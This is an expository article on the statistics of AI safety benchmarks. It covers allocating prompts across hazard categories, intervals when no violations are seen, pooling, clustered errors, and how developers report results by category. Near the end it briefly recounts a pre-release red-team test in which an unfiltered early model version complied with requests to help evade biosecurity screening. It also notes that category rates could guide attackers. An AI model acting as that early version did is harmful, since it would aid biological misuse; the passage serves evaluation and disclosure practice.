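Real hazard rates suggest that equal counts, the cautious choice, often require few extra prompts. Neyman's rule would save about 8% of the prompts compared with equal counts at the average baseline rates in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. With physical hazards weighted three to one, the saving would be about 17%. The rule would also cut violent crimes from 24 prompts to about ten because their rate was so low. That is enough for estimating the total but gives a poor estimate of the rate for violent crimes, so a designer may want to set a minimum count for every category.

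Evaluators can also learn the rates as they sample. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats allocation as a series of decisions, each based on the results so far. Evaluators can instead estimate the spread from a cheaper model, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They had the cheaper model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers disagreed. They then sampled more heavily from the groups with more disagreement and graded the target model's answers to the sampled questions.

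Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than simple random sampling to reach the same accuracy, or 22.9% fewer on average. In a separate test on one benchmark, the method reduced the mean squared error by 16%, compared with 9% for equal or proportional counts in the same groups. Neyman's rule with perfect knowledge of the target model would have reduced it by 17%.

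Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to every group's estimated spread to avoid relying too heavily on the estimates. Because the estimated spread can't exceed 0.5, their formula never samples one group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The offset also matters for safety tests, where a small pilot may find no violations in a category and Neyman's rule without an offset would then give that category no further prompts. The experiments used questions with checkable answers, grouped by difficulty, so the savings may not carry over to hazard categories.

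### A quick check on a set of weights

Before any results are in, an evaluator can estimate the cost of a weighting with a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. If response $i$ has weight $\omega_i$ in the total, Kish's *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2 / n_k}.$$

The second form applies when category $k$ has total weight $w_k$, spread evenly over its $n_k$ prompts. Healthcare Economist, a blog, describes the result as the approximate size of an equal-probability sample that would be equally precise. For the equal-category average on 700, 250 and 50 prompts, that size is 354. Under the jailbreak benchmark's three-to-one weighting, the 264 plain prompts give the same precision as about 208 equally weighted prompts.

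Kish's formula ignores differences in spread between categories. It predicts that equal weighting makes the variance of model A's total 2.8 times as large, but the true factor is 12 because the extra weight falls on the category with the most variable responses. The formula can also overstate the loss of precision. It gives Neyman's counts an effective size of 829 and equal counts the full 1,000, although Neyman's counts are more precise. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that Kish derived the formula for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. Unequal weights can be efficient when the spread differs markedly between groups.

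### When a category has no violations

If model B had given zero violating responses instead of one to the 50 weapons prompts, the standard error of its weapons rate would be zero, as if 50 prompts were enough to prove the model perfectly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the usual error bars for this. Their simulations show the problem extends beyond zero counts. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate, they recommend Wilson intervals, which remain sensible near 0% and 100%, or simple Bayesian ones. For model A's ten violations in 50 weapons prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 33%.

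If the true rate of unsafe responses is $p$, the chance of 50 safe responses in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. The 95% upper limit for 0 unsafe responses out of 50 is therefore about 6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication. After $n$ patients, the upper limit is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is more than 30.

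Reweighting makes this uncertainty matter more. If model B's true weapons rate were 5.8% instead of zero, its pooled rate would rise by 0.3 points, but its equal-category average would rise by 1.9 points.

A category with few prompts can produce no failures even when the model's true failure rate is high. If a model has no failures on SORRY-Bench's ten prompts for a topic, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 26%. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard, the limit is 0.3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a catastrophic hazard, the need to rule out low failure rates may be a better reason to use many prompts than the precision of any total score.

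Adding up such limits is a mistake. If a model passed all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, using the 26% limit for every topic would give an overall limit of 26%. But 440 safe responses would be very unlikely if the average rate of unsafe responses were above 0.7%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits in this way makes the result even more pessimistic.

Bayesian intervals can have the same problem. The method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest for a single rate starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After ten safe responses, it estimates a violation rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. Averaging that estimate over 44 topics gives 8.3% for a model with no violations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what is already known about the rate, because supposedly neutral or conservative assumptions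 can backfire in later calculations.

### Borrowing information from other categories

One source of such knowledge is the other categories. In *partial pooling*, an analyst pulls a category's observed rate towards a prediction based on other data, and pulls harder when the category has few prompts. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use the estimate

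$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{A}{A + \sigma_k^2}\, r_k + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{A + \sigma_k^2}\, f_k.$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the observed rate, and $A$ is the variance of the true rates around their predictions.

Suppose other data predict a rate of 6% for each of model A's hazards, and true rates typically differ from such predictions by 6 points. Combining these predictions with the observed rates hardly changes the hate rate, which is based on 700 prompts. The weapons rate falls from 20% to 13.4%, because the observed rate gets only 53% of the weight. For categories of this size, the typical error would fall from 5.7 points to 4.1.

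Partial pooling introduces bias. If model A's true weapons rate is 20%, the estimate will be about 6.6 points too low on average, which will make the equal-category average 2.2 points too low. The typical error for weapons will rise to 7.2 points, which is worse than without pooling. This is a serious drawback in safety testing, because partial pooling understates risk most in the categories where a model is unexpectedly bad.

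On average, though, the method makes estimates more accurate. On multiple-choice tests, Fogliato and colleagues found that it reduced the mean squared error by about 30% compared with using each group's own average. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' success on the same questions and the way the tasks were grouped into benchmarks. Pulling every task type's estimate towards a common average without this information barely helped.

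A safety benchmark with a dozen hazards therefore gains little from partial pooling unless it has good predictors, such as earlier models' results on the same prompts. Even then, it should report the unadjusted counts alongside the estimates so that readers can see whether pooling has lowered an unusually high rate.

### Prompts that share a template

All these formulas assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Prompts from one template often don't. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it will probably also refuse when the template turns the request into a question about whether to build one. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

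$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template or other source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same source.

In MLCommons' trial benchmark, 100 hate fragments produced 27,250 prompts, and 100 fragments about sex-related crimes produced 2,050. Kaur uses a correlation of 0.1 to illustrate modest clustering. If prompts from the same fragment had that correlation, the hate prompts would be equivalent to about 970 independent prompts and those about sex-related crimes to about 700. The hate set would then provide only 1.4 times as much information with 13 times as many prompts. More variants of the same 100 fragments could not raise either figure above 1,000, so writing new fragments would help much more.

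The correlation can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.896. All its questions together give about as much precision as 130 independent ones, and correcting for the correlation widens a typical 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

Repeated responses to one prompt are correlated too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At those values, five responses to one prompt give only as much precision as 1.0 to 1.5 responses to separate prompts.

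Miller proposed *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that estimates the effect of these correlations from the results themselves. With $s_{i,c}$ as the score on prompt $i$ from source $c$, and $\bar{s}$ as the mean score on all $n$ prompts, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}.$$

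The added products are positive when prompts from the same source tend to score above or below the mean together. If prompts from the same source always score the same, each source counts as one observation. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, three times the ordinary 0.44. For a weighted safety score, if the hazards don't share sources, an evaluator can calculate the clustered error within each hazard, multiply its square by the squared weight and add up the results. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors from evaluation results.

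The method needs a reasonable number of sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and measured how much a model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is closely related to using clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%.

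Qiu got closer to 95% by first estimating the correlation on other questions and then widening the ordinary intervals to match. The makers of a safety benchmark could do the same with an earlier version's results, if they had recorded which template produced each prompt.

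## Reporting results by category

*Stratified reporting* means publishing the rate, count and uncertainty for each category. Readers need the category rates to calculate a total with different weights, separate a rate effect from a mix effect, or check for a reversal.

### What the table has to contain

Suppose model A answers its 1,000 prompts again with the same category rates, but the judge returns no verdict on ten of the responses about weapons. A complete report could look like this.

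| Hazard category | Prompts written | Responses scored | Violations | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Weight in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 700 | 700 | 14 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.3% | 70.7% |
| Fraud | 250 | 250 | 10 | 4% | 2.2% to 7.2% | 25.3% |
| Weapons | 50 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10.5% to 34.8% | 4.0% |
| Scored responses, pooled | 1,000 | 990 | 32 | 3.2% | | 100% |

A reader who prefers other weights can put them in the last column, multiply each by its category's rate and add up the results.

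| Weighting | Hate | Fraud | Weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses scored (as published) | 70.7% | 25.3% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Prompts written | 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8.7% |
| Weapons three times as serious as the others | 20% | 20% | 60% | 13.2% |
| Invented traffic, mostly about fraud | 5% | 94% | 1% | 4.1% |

Readers can also use the counts to calculate the standard error of each new total. For the 13.2% total, it is 3.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 40 weapons responses, so the figure is not precise to a tenth of a point.

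A report needs both the number of prompts written and the number scored because unscored responses can matter more under one weighting than another. If the ten unscored weapons responses were all safe, the weapons rate would be 16%, and if they were all violations it would be 36%. The equal-category average could therefore be from 7.3% to 14.0%, while violations divided by all 1,000 prompts could only be from 3.2% to 4.2%. The report should also state whether the evaluator excluded unscored responses or counted them as safe or as violations.

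Category failure rates alone aren't enough to compare two models on the same prompts, because the standard error of the difference depends on how many prompts both models failed. Model A failed on 14 hate prompts in the original test and model B on 35. If B failed on the same 14 and 21 others, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 0.65 points. If they never failed on the same prompt, it is 0.99 points. An evaluator can show the overlap by adding the number of prompts that only A failed and the number that only B failed in each category. The table should also include the number of templates, since prompts from one template aren't independent evidence.

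### What the software prints by default

Many evaluators combine categories using their software's default method. In UK AISI's Inspect, a function called `grouped()` calculates a result for each category and an overall result labelled "all". UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains that "all" covers every sample by default, which makes it a pooled rate. A user who wants the mean of the category results has to set `all="groups"`. For model A's original results, the default gives 3.4% and `all="groups"` gives 8.7%, and both appear under the same label unless the user changes it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* lists a third setting, which leaves out the overall result.

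The documentation's example shows an ordinary standard error next to the grouped results, but that error is for the mean over all samples. If the user changes only the "all" setting, model A's 8.7% will appear with a standard error of about 0.6 points instead of the correct 1.9.

Another popular tool is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, made by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks*, a user can group several tests and ask for a combined score. By default, the `weight_by_size` option weights each test by its number of questions, so a test with 200 questions counts four times as much as one with 50. Turning it off gives every test equal weight. The harness reports a combined score only for groups that define one, so a benchmark maker can also publish the separate results without a total.

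Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, explains in its help pages that its interface averages grouped experiments equally, whatever their size. It calls the resulting comparisons inaccurate when sizes differ and supplies a database query that weights by size instead. That advice is right for someone who wants the pooled rate, but the equal average is already correct for someone who considers the categories equally important.

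An older piece of evaluation code, *eval gauntlet callback*, offers weights that are equal, proportional to sample size or proportional to the logarithm of sample size. Logarithmic weights would give model A a total of 7.1%. They are a compromise between the other two, but it is hard to think of a safety question that calls for them.

When several models judge a response, Inspect by default leaves the response unscored unless more than half of them agree on a verdict. With two judges, any disagreement excludes the response from the category's rate. Judges probably disagree most in categories with unclear rules, such as copyright, so those categories may lose the most responses.

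When a value is missing, another Inspect function, `aggregate()`, lets users stop with an error, skip the sample or count the value as zero. UK AISI recommends zero for users who want a constant denominator. Safety evaluators should first check what zero means, because if 1 stands for a violation, counting missing values as zero marks them as safe.

### What MLCommons and the AI companies publish

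MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the public results page for AILuminate, gives each system one overall grade and links to a detailed report with grades by hazard. MLCommons has published the number of prompts per hazard and the rule for turning violations into grades, so readers can work out how the hazards are weighted.

However, grades are too coarse for a reader to reweight. A grade of Good covers violation rates of roughly 6% to 17% for hate and 12% to 37% for weapons, so two systems with the same grade on every hazard could have overall rates that differ by nearly a factor of three. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark gives average violation rates for all eleven hazards, which made the three-to-one reweighting possible.

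Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a reader loses without category rates. (According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), upgraded versions followed in November.) Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reported the share that drew a harmless response. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

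That definition suggests a pooled rate, but the results don't include prompt counts or weights for the 16 areas. Anthropic attributes more than half of the gap to illegal substances, and smaller shares to disordered eating and targeted violence.

This is helpful, but the difference on illegal substances could still be large or small. Half of the 1.67-point gap is 0.84 points. If the 16 areas had equal weight, Fable 5.1's harmless rate on illegal substances must have been at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. If that area supplied a fifth of the prompts, a difference of just over 4 points would have been enough. Someone deciding whether to use the model in a drug counselling service would want to know how large the difference was.

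Counts would also help explain why Anthropic gives a margin of error of ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 but ±0.16 for Opus 5. If all responses were independent, this difference would mean that Fable 5.1's rate came from about one fifteenth as many responses as Opus 5's. This may be partly because Anthropic combines results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, and Fable 5.1 offers only one. But that should account for only a factor of about two in the number of responses, so Anthropic may also have used fewer repetitions for Fable 5.1 or calculated its margin differently.

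Anthropic gives more detail on child safety, which has its own table of rates and margins. It charts each risk area separately for tests with long conversations. For its new test of influence operations, it reports using 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, which makes 160 conversations per model.

| Published result | Results by category | Counts | How the total is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Grades for each hazard | 1,000 prompts per hazard | Overall violation rate, relative to a reference system |
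| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | Average rates for each hazard | 24 plain prompts per hazard, eight systems | Equal weights |
| Anthropic, single requests | Separate rates for child safety; main differences in words | Not given | Share of prompts, with no weights stated |
| Anthropic, long conversations | Chart for each risk area | 160 conversations for influence operations | No total |

The list of categories can change between cards. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the company added illegal substances as a category, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child-safety categories. The card still gave one overall rate. Each new card reports older models' results on the updated tests, so comparisons within a card are sound, but comparing overall rates across cards is riskier.

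OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, gives test results in separate sections on challenging prompts, users under 18, images and jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* summarises the main result for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in words. Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming, and refused fewer harmless requests.

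A better overall score can hide a worse result on some hazard. If a new model improved in every category, its developer could say so in one sentence. Readers would learn more from this than from the overall score, because the improvement would hold under any weights, as long as both models were scored with the same ones.

Readers who reweight published figures should also note which version they used. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it may update model cards, for example with new evaluations. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication and listed the changes in a dated log, which makes the version easier to identify.

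### Does anyone want a table?

Publishing an overall score next to the category table helps buyers who are comparing many chatbots and may not want to read a table for each. It also helps regulators, who may need a pass-or-fail threshold. AILuminate already pairs an overall grade with hazard grades, and a purchasing rule can use both, for example by allowing at most 5% unsafe responses overall and at most 10% on any hazard.

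People will often quote the total and ignore the table of results by category. Even Inspect reduces each evaluation to a single headline number in its log listing and progress display. By default this is the first metric of the first score, although the user can name another. Publishers can limit the damage by including the weighting in the number's name, so that anyone who copies "3.4%, weighted by prompt count" also copies the warning.

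Some readers will average the category rates themselves. This is fine if they want to weight the categories equally and know they are doing so. But if they are trying to reproduce the published total, they will get 8.7% for model A and suspect an error. Printing both the pooled rate and the equal-category average, with labels, prevents this confusion.

Some category scores should not be averaged at all. Anthropic grades long conversations with different criteria for each risk area and warns against comparing scores across areas. A mean of those scores would have no clear meaning under any weights, so Anthropic is right to chart them without a total.

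Testing many categories also produces false positives. If two models are equally safe and an analyst tests each of $K$ categories for a difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^K$, which is 46% for AILuminate's 12 hazards and 90% for SORRY-Bench's 44 topics.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of categories. With 1,000 prompts per hazard and violation rates near 5%, a difference between two models would have to exceed about 2.8 percentage points to be significant, instead of 1.9, which is a tolerable increase. With ten prompts per topic and rates near 30%, it would have to exceed 67 points instead of 40, so almost no differences would be significant.

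Retesting is often better than correcting for multiple comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, twelve comparisons produce 0.6 false alarms on average, and repeating each suspicious comparison with fresh prompts reduces that to about 0.03. A reader who cared about one hazard before seeing any results doesn't need a correction for the others.

Publishing a total gives readers one comparison that the evaluator chose in advance, and they can treat the category results as leads to check. If developers leave out the table, they still see every category and decide which to mention. When a company names three of 16 categories, readers can't judge how surprising those results are without seeing the other 13.

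Small categories give noisy rates, and counts and suitable intervals show readers how noisy, which a total next to the table doesn't. The type of interval matters. In Anthropic's child-safety table, Fable 5.1's harmless rate is 99.90% ± 0.15 points, which extends past 100%, and several perfect scores have no margin. Wilson intervals, which UK AISI recommends for yes-or-no scores, can't extend past 100%. An evaluator can also merge small categories in the main table if the separate counts appear in an appendix. Hiding a noisy category completely is worse, because its noise still affects the total and readers can't see it.

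The objection that category results help attackers is harder to answer. Malicious users who see a 20% violation rate on weapons learn where to try. This usually gives them little, because anyone with access to a chatbot can send it a few requests about each hazard, and a category rate doesn't reveal which prompts worked. But an unfixed weakness in a very dangerous area is a good reason to delay publishing that category's rate.

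SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how delaying publication can work. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, ran several tests on OpenAI's model before release, including requests for help in evading screening. When OpenAI turned off the separate filters around the model, an early version rarely refused these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published its account on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release, so readers learned of the weakness only after it was fixed.

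If a publisher withholds one category's rate, readers may be able to work it out from the total. Suppose model A's developer publishes all the prompt counts, the pooled rate of 3.4%, and the rates for hate and fraud, but leaves the weapons rate blank. A reader can subtract 14 hate violations and 10 fraud violations from the total of 34, which leaves 10 violations in 50 weapons responses, or 20%. Statistical offices often prevent this kind of subtraction by blanking out a second cell when they protect confidential figures. A benchmark maker can instead publish a total for the remaining categories, here 24 violations in 950 responses, or 2.5%, and state that it excludes weapons.
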